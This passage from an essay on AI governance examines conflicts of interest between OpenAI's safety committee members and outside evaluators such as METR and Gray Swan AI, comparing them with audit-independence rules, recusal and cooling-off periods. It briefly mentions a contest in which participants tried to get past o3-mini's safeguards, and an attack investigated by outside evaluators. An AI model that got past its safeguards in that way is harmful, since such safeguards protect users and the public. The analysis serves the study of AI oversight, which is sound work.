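The committee has already received one complaint in which METR's interests were at stake. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly over how they had shared information when working with outsiders. They replied with an open letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and the three feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside evaluators.

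The letter is their own account. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time, while new policies were still being written. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so their worst fears did not come true, although the agreement was narrower than METR had wanted.

Such a letter would bring two organisations from Christiano's past into one dispute. Sympathy for METR would incline him to support its access, and perhaps the employee who had arranged it, while sympathy for OpenAI, where he once ran a team, would incline him to support management. An outsider who saw only his vote could not tell which sympathy had influenced him, or whether he had judged only on the evidence.

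Former employees of evaluators also work on management's side. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he went to OpenAI to work on alignment evaluations, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their position resembles that of a former auditor who works in a client's finance department. Lennox found that audit firms were more likely to give clean opinions in such cases. But the three left after a conflict in which they had wanted more outside scrutiny, so a background at an evaluator doesn't always make a company's employee want an easier assessment.

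### Kolter and Gray Swan AI

Kolter co-founded a business, Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for security flaws and sells protection against them. In January 2025, while he chaired the committee, contestants on Gray Swan's platform tried to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI published the results in the model's safety documentation.

A founder's shares gain value when the company does well, including when a well-known developer uses its services. So any stake Kolter still holds is a present financial interest, and waiting would not remove it. By contrast, Christiano's role at METR has ended, and METR does not charge for its assessments. The nearest comparison in auditing would be a committee chair who owned part of the audit firm, and the SEC's rules would not let that firm audit the chair's company.

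The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect. A jailbreaking contest provides a small part of the evidence on a model, whereas an audit firm gives an opinion on all of a company's accounts. Kolter could also deal with the conflict fairly easily by leaving the room when Gray Swan's results or contracts come up, but he could not leave for every question of model security, because his expertise in that subject is a large part of his value as chair.

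### Anthropic and other companies

The best comparison at another company also involves Christiano. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with the power to elect some of the company's directors. He took the role shortly before or after METR separated from ARC. METR's earliest listed evaluation had covered Anthropic's Claude as well as GPT-4. Christiano left the trust in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

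His tie to METR was stronger then than it is now, but he had fewer occasions to act on it, because choosing directors doesn't require a trustee to decide whether a particular test was sound. A trustee who thought too highly of METR could still have affected Anthropic's oversight, for example by preferring directors who relied on METR's reports, but the effect would have been indirect and very hard to trace.

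xAI has also given METR access, so a former METR adviser on xAI's board would be in a similar position. At Google DeepMind and Meta, the question depends partly on corporate structure, because the directors of their large public companies oversee many other products and may never read an evaluator's report on one model. It is unclear whether any director at these three companies has such a tie to an evaluator.

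Company announcements are a poor source for finding committee members' ties to outside evaluators. The Foundation's notice about Christiano describes his work at OpenAI, ARC and CAISI in some detail but leaves out METR. The tie appears on METR's own page about its former advisers. To map these ties across the industry, a researcher would need to start with the evaluators' past staff, advisers and directors, then look for the same names on company boards.

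### Reactions to the appointment

Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation, said that Christiano's government experience and technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. In the same announcement, the Foundation called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". This is an argument about scrutiny of management, since the prevailing assumptions at OpenAI are largely management's.

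Several AI safety researchers objected to the connection with OpenAI. One argued that ties to the company had previously led safety researchers, including Christiano, to act with less integrity, and left a research community in which Christiano's views were influential. Others regretted losing an outspoken expert, because directors tend to soften what they say in public. Some worried that Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly, which seemed a bad sign for someone who might one day have to expose wrongdoing. He replied at length, confirming that he had signed the standard agreement and saying that he owned no OpenAI equity. At least one of the people who had raised the matter found his reply reasonable.

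Christiano's supporters argued that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and try to change them from inside, even if they lose their public voice. One thought technical work for OpenAI was unethical but a seat on its oversight board was defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and say why if the committee proved useless. Some people also doubted how much power the committee has in practice, whatever the settlement says.

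The concern behind all these objections is that he would be too soft on management. An objection based on METR would be that he accepts METR's findings too easily, and it would apply even if his record with OpenAI were spotless. Selling OpenAI shares could help with the first problem and staying out of discussions of METR's reports could help with the second, but neither step would address both. The public argument was mostly about whether he would be too soft on management.

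Christiano's stated views are some evidence of whether he would challenge management and question the evaluator's reports. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He does not think the AI industry is on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. These beliefs give him a strong reason to challenge management. They also give him a reason to question a reassuring report, which a member with a tie to the evaluator would otherwise be most likely to accept without scrutiny. But his views and his past at METR would both incline him to believe an alarming report, so the committee would need somebody else to ask whether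 the alarm was justified.

### Why nobody can yet measure the effect

A tie to the evaluator is not evidence of lax scrutiny. Showing that Christiano's past at METR had changed his behaviour would require a record of what he asked, but OpenAI does not publish the committee's minutes or votes, or the board resolution that defines its authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the resolution and to explain, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the committee has delayed models.

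Such an account would help outsiders judge the committee, but it would be little help in judging one member. Suppose the committee delayed two models in the year before Christiano joined and five in the year after. His expertise or his sympathy for METR might explain the rise. But he arrived within two months of the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, just as OpenAI was promising outside assessors more access and preparing to release models with more dangerous capabilities. A committee without such ties would probably have delayed more releases too.

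If the minutes named speakers, readers could make a narrower comparison between the questions Christiano asked about METR's reports and those he asked about Apollo's or Transluce's. The four assessors examine different things with different access, so a fair comparison would need reports of similar quality on similar subjects. With a few reports a year from each assessor, it would take a long time to collect enough comparable ones.

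## Independence rules for AI evaluators and safety committees

Nobody can yet measure how Christiano's past at METR affects his scrutiny, but companies and evaluators still have to decide how to handle ties like his. Most of their policies and agreements concern the relationship between an evaluator and the company it tests. They mostly don't cover committee members who used to work for the evaluator.

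### The evaluators' own policies

METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest in its assessments of companies where possible, and to disclosing any that remain in its reports. That commitment is broad enough to cover its tie to Christiano, a former adviser who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. METR's staff might soften a criticism of OpenAI because an old friend shares responsibility for the problem, or they might expect him to read the criticism sympathetically. METR can't remove him from the committee, but it could disclose the tie in one sentence of its next report on OpenAI, though no regulator would penalise it for not doing so.

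METR's funding rules are more specific. It depends mainly on donations and refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rules don't cover METR's reliance on free use of the companies' models, which a company could withdraw. They also apparently let a member of OpenAI's safety committee donate, because an outside director is not normally an employee. The donor would then have a current tie to an evaluator whose reports the committee reads.

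Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on evaluating it. A safety committee could likewise exclude members with a financial interest in an evaluator from discussions of its work. This rule would apply to Kolter if he still holds a stake in Gray Swan AI, but not to Christiano, who has no known financial interest in METR.

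FAR.AI, another AI safety research organisation, limits its combined revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its annual total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The cap is meant to keep FAR.AI independent of the developers, but it also limits how much paid work a loyal former employee on a developer's committee could send to FAR.AI. A similar cap might have prevented some of the harm in New Zealand, where committees with retired partners as members bought extra consulting from those partners' old firms. It would not prevent favours that involve no money, such as accepting a weak report.

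Transluce has agreed to let OpenAI screen Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest before approving them. Transluce's published terms give it no matching right to object to a committee member, even though the committee can settle disputes between Transluce and OpenAI. If a founder of a rival evaluator joined the committee, Transluce could complain, but neither the member nor OpenAI would have to act.

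Transluce also has its own independence policy, and it will report against AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that covers minimum operating conditions. This reporting helps readers judge whether OpenAI restricted the work, for example by refusing a request for more access, but they could still be unaware that somebody on the committee used to work for Transluce. Evaluators could easily disclose such ties by listing, in each report, any of their former staff, advisers and directors who now oversee the company being evaluated.

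### What the companies have promised

OpenAI developed the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols with input from the assessors. A cooling-off period could protect OpenAI's secrets by barring assessors from moving to a rival, or it could discourage them from going easy on a future employer by barring them from joining OpenAI. The companies seem to care most about secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. It wouldn't affect someone who left an evaluator and later joined a safety committee.

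To apply to future committee members, a cooling-off period would have to cover board seats as well as jobs, and someone other than the company would have to enforce it. If the period exists only in an agreement between OpenAI and an assessor, they can agree to waive it. Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, by contrast, an audit firm loses its independence even if the client is happy with the appointment.

OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware address the company's own interests. The group Not For Private Gain welcomed the attorneys general's recognition that shareholders and the public have conflicting interests in decisions about safety and security, but regretted that the duty to put the mission first did not explicitly extend to other decisions, such as lobbying. The rule that some directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board has a similar aim, since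 it separates them from the corporation.

A past role at METR, which has no shareholders and no seat on OpenAI's boards, triggers neither commitment. Christiano still owes the Foundation the general duty of loyalty that any nonprofit director owes, and voting to please old friends would breach it. But proving a breach would require evidence of his motive, which outsiders lack.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. The accord also covers a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI has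 presented its embedded assessments as part of meeting these commitments.

An auditor can be independent of the company even if the board committee that reads its report is full of the auditor's former staff. A promise to use an independent auditor therefore doesn't rule out ties between committee members and the auditor, unless "independent" also means independent of the committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that interpreted the word narrowly would face criticism but no legal penalty.

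State legislators have proposed regulating evaluators directly. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Both proposals mainly addressed who may audit or certify AI. State rules for evaluators, whether in these bills or in Illinois's SB 315, can apply to someone like Christiano only if they also cover the people who oversee evaluators.

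Auditing once had a similar gap, which the SEC closed by extending section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to directors. An AI law could likewise cover anyone with a safety oversight role. It would have to set a waiting period and decide whether a breach disqualifies the evaluator or the committee member. Disqualifying the evaluator is a heavy penalty in a field this small, because the company might not find a comparable replacement.

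### Audit tests applied to Christiano

Whether Christiano would have met the audit rules depends on which event starts the cooling-off period. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reported on its test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half years before Christiano joined the committee. If that test was his last work on OpenAI's models, he would have met a three-year requirement with six months to spare.

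A test based on his departure from METR's board is harder to meet. The date he left is not public, so the table uses three possible dates. December 2023 is about as early as he could have left, because METR had only just separated from ARC. April 2024, when he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, would have been a natural time to step down. January 2025 is an example of a later departure.

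| Start of the waiting period | One-year test in September 2026 | Two-year test | Three-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report, March 2023 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Left METR's board in December 2023 (assumed) | Passes | Passes | Fails until December 2026 |
| Left in April 2024 (assumed) | Passes | Passes | Fails until April 2027 |
| Left in January 2025 (assumed) | Passes | Fails until January 2027 | Fails until January 2028 |

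The current New York Stock Exchange rule combines the two approaches, so Christiano would pass unless he had worked on METR's later tests of OpenAI models, such as its test of GPT-5. Under the exchange's older rule, which covered anyone recently affiliated with the auditor, he would have failed on all three assumed dates.

The choice between these tests should depend on the worry. If the worry is that a member might defend evaluations he designed, he needs distance from that work, so the 2023 date matters. If it is friendship or identification with METR, the date he left the board matters more, and so does any contact he has kept with its staff. Neither date helps much in predicting whether he would be lenient.

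Evaluators also lack features that make the audit tests easy to apply. An audit has a named client, a financial year and a partner who signs the opinion. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had piloted "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but did not yet have formal arrangements. A rule for AI would have to specify whether a pilot counts as an evaluation, and whether commenting on a draft counts as working on the evaluation. The SEC exempts people who spent ten hours or less on an audit, and a similar threshold could be used for advisers if evaluators keep records of their time.

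A rule also has to define which organisation counts as the evaluator. Dwarkesh Patel introduced Christiano as head of ARC on his podcast in November 2026. If a rule treated ARC as the organisation that had evaluated GPT-4, Christiano would have a current tie and would fail it for as long as he ran ARC. That seems too harsh, because METR now does the evaluations and is separate from ARC. But a rule that ignored predecessors completely would be easy to evade, because an evaluator could move its testing staff into a new organisation, and everyone who stayed behind would immediately have no tie to it.

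Christiano's past at OpenAI raises fewer difficulties. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he left its technical staff in 2021, so at least four and a half years had passed when he joined the committee. The stock exchanges let a company count a former employee as independent after three years, so he would pass that test. He would fail any test that covered his advisory role at CAISI, because he still held it when he joined the committee.

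If he left METR's board in December 2023, a three-year rule would have kept him off the committee for only about three more months. During those months, OpenAI was negotiating how much outside evaluators could see and publish. A member with evaluation experience would have been particularly useful then, but the negotiations were also an unusually good opportunity to favour METR.

### Disclosure and recusal

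Disclosure takes almost no effort. The OpenAI Foundation could have listed Christiano's roles at METR when it announced his appointment, along with their dates, any work on OpenAI's models and any remaining payments. If the same information were available for every committee member, researchers could begin to compare members with and without ties.

Disclosure is less dependable inside the committee. Experiments suggest that declaring a conflict can make an adviser more biased and that listeners may feel pressure to follow the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that this pressure weakened when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when listeners could decide in private. A committee's chair could therefore announce a member's tie to the evaluator before a meeting and collect the other members' written objections before that member speaks.

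Recusal is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because colleagues don't have to guess how much to discount the member's opinion. Experiments by Moore and colleagues support recusal, since people who had briefly taken a side gave biased valuations even in private and when offered a reward for accuracy. American data on audit committees weaken the case for it. Companies whose committees included former partners of their audit firm did at least as well as others on most measures, and those partners were free to take part in overseeing their old firms.

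How much a committee loses by recusing an affiliated expert depends on how the other members behave when the expert is in the room. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that three outsiders each notice 30% of the serious flaws in evaluators' reports and pursue 90% of those they notice, while the expert notices 60% and pursues 60% of those. If all four work independently, they pursue about 15 of 20 serious flaws. Without the expert, the outsiders pursue about 12, so recusal leaves nearly three more flaws unpursued.

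But if the outsiders drop every objection that the expert doesn't share, the committee pursues only the 7.2 flaws the expert finds, and recusal raises the total to about 12. This calculation favors the outsiders by assuming that they miss different flaws. In practice, people without technical training would probably all miss the difficult ones. If an unaffiliated expert replaced one of the three outsiders, the independent committee would find only about two fewer flaws after the affiliated member left.

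Recusal also need not cover every METR report in full. If METR complained to the committee that OpenAI had refused it access, Christiano would be judging a dispute involving an organisation he had helped to govern. His colleagues could resolve most of that dispute without knowing how to test a model, so they would have little need of him. They would have more need of his expertise when considering a technical finding. He could explain the method and answer questions, then leave before the others decide whether to accept the finding.

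Full recusal would be difficult when a release depends on METR's report. The committee weighs that report with everything else it knows about the model, and a member can't easily vote on the release without forming an opinion of one of the main pieces of evidence. If the member stayed out of the release decision altogether, the committee would lose someone who might press management for safeguards, which is a lot to give up to avoid possible leniency towards METR.

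### Look-back periods in a small field

A three-year look-back would exclude a large part of the field. METR became a separate organisation in late 2023, so until late 2026 a rule covering all its former employees and directors would have excluded everyone who had left since then. By contrast, a listed company can choose among the thousands of former partners who left an old audit firm long ago.

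Limiting the rule to people who worked on this company's models would help less at an evaluator than at an audit firm. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website and has tested OpenAI's models repeatedly, so many of its staff have probably worked on at least one of those tests. At a large audit firm, only a small fraction of the partners ever work for a particular client.

Evaluators and AI companies also compete for the same people. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that the companies' safety arguments were becoming more complex and depended on details of how they trained their models. METR therefore had to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies. A committee that wants someone who understands those arguments must choose from the same small group. If it rules out recent evaluators and recent employees of AI companies because of their ties, it may be left with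 academics who have never seen a company's internal evidence. Those academics might still be good overseers, but they would have to rely heavily on the evaluator to explain its work.

There is little evidence that three years is long enough to reduce loyalty. Neither the survey of former auditors nor the survey of college alumni found a significant association between loyalty and time since leaving. A waiting period can still discourage friendly reports and self-review, but one year might achieve much of what three would for those purposes.

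A waiting period based on completed work could suit AI better than one based on years. Under a rule like the test in the international code for accountants, a member would have to wait until the evaluator had finished an assessment without the member's help, using tests the member had not designed. This could take a few months where methods change quickly and much longer where they don't. The rule would address the concern that people defend their own methods, although researchers have not tested whether this happens on safety committees. The main burden would be keeping a record of who designed each test.

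Payments need a separate rule with no time limit, as in Rule 2-01. Few nonprofit evaluators offer anything like the lifetime pensions at audit firms, so the rule would exclude hardly anyone now. It may matter more as larger businesses enter the field. Reuters reported that Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting group Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A former Faculty employee could hold Accenture shares for decades after leaving.

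### A majority without ties

Requiring most of a committee's members to have no tie to the evaluator is much less restrictive than excluding everyone who has one. A committee of five could still include two former METR advisers. The rule should count ties to each evaluator separately, because Kolter's connection to Gray Swan AI gives him no obvious reason to favour METR.

Lennox and Park's study offers some support, because companies with more independent audit committees hired their officers' former audit firms less often. But a majority without ties to the evaluator can vote down a weak report only if someone notices that it's weak. If the two former METR advisers are the only members who understand METR's tests, the other three may follow their lead. The majority therefore needs at least one technical expert, so part of the recruiting problem remains.

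A member with ties to the evaluator should probably not chair the committee when it discusses that evaluator. In the Chinese study by He, Pittman and colleagues, the association between social ties and worse audits was stronger when the connected member was the chair. Nasdaq likewise does not let a director who fails its independence test chair the audit committee. Handing over the chair for one agenda item takes almost no effort and keeps the member's expertise available.

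### A second evaluator

The remaining remedy is to have two evaluators examine the same question separately. Members without ties to an evaluator can then compare the two reports, even if they can't repeat either one's tests. This helps most when a single report would be reassuring and nobody in the meeting would have a reason to dispute it. If the two reports disagreed, the committee would have something to resolve, and colleagues could see whether a member with ties always sided with the same evaluator.

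The study of credit analysts supports the idea, since comparing their ratings with a second agency's showed that they were lenient towards future employers. But OpenAI's four embedded assessors cover different subjects, so the committee doesn't yet get a second opinion on any one finding.

Two evaluators may also miss the same problems. Suppose each finds 60% of a model's serious problems. If their findings are statistically independent, together they find 84%. But if the company's limits on access hide 30% of the problems from both, and each finds six-sevenths of the rest (still 60% of the total), together they find only about 69%. Two evaluators who rely on AI agents for analysis, as the Hugging Face investigators did, might also make the same mistakes if their agents run on the same model.

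A second evaluation also requires more computing power, more staff time at the company and more outsiders with access to secrets. Reuters described a bar on working at two companies at once, which would make evaluators scarcer if it applied to whole organisations. Three AI companies that each wanted two embedded evaluators would then need six organisations instead of perhaps two. New evaluators could fill the gap, but they may have less freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms that are new to it. A newcomer brought in to check an established evaluator might therefore need the company's permission to publish a disagreement.

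Managers choosing a second evaluator might prefer one likely to reassure them, just as companies that appointed stock analysts to their boards favoured those who had recommended their shares. The safety committee could choose the second evaluator instead, as an audit committee chooses the auditor, if it had a budget and staff to manage the contract. Using a second evaluator only for the findings on which a release depends would keep the cost down, and committee members without ties to the first evaluator could decide which findings those are.
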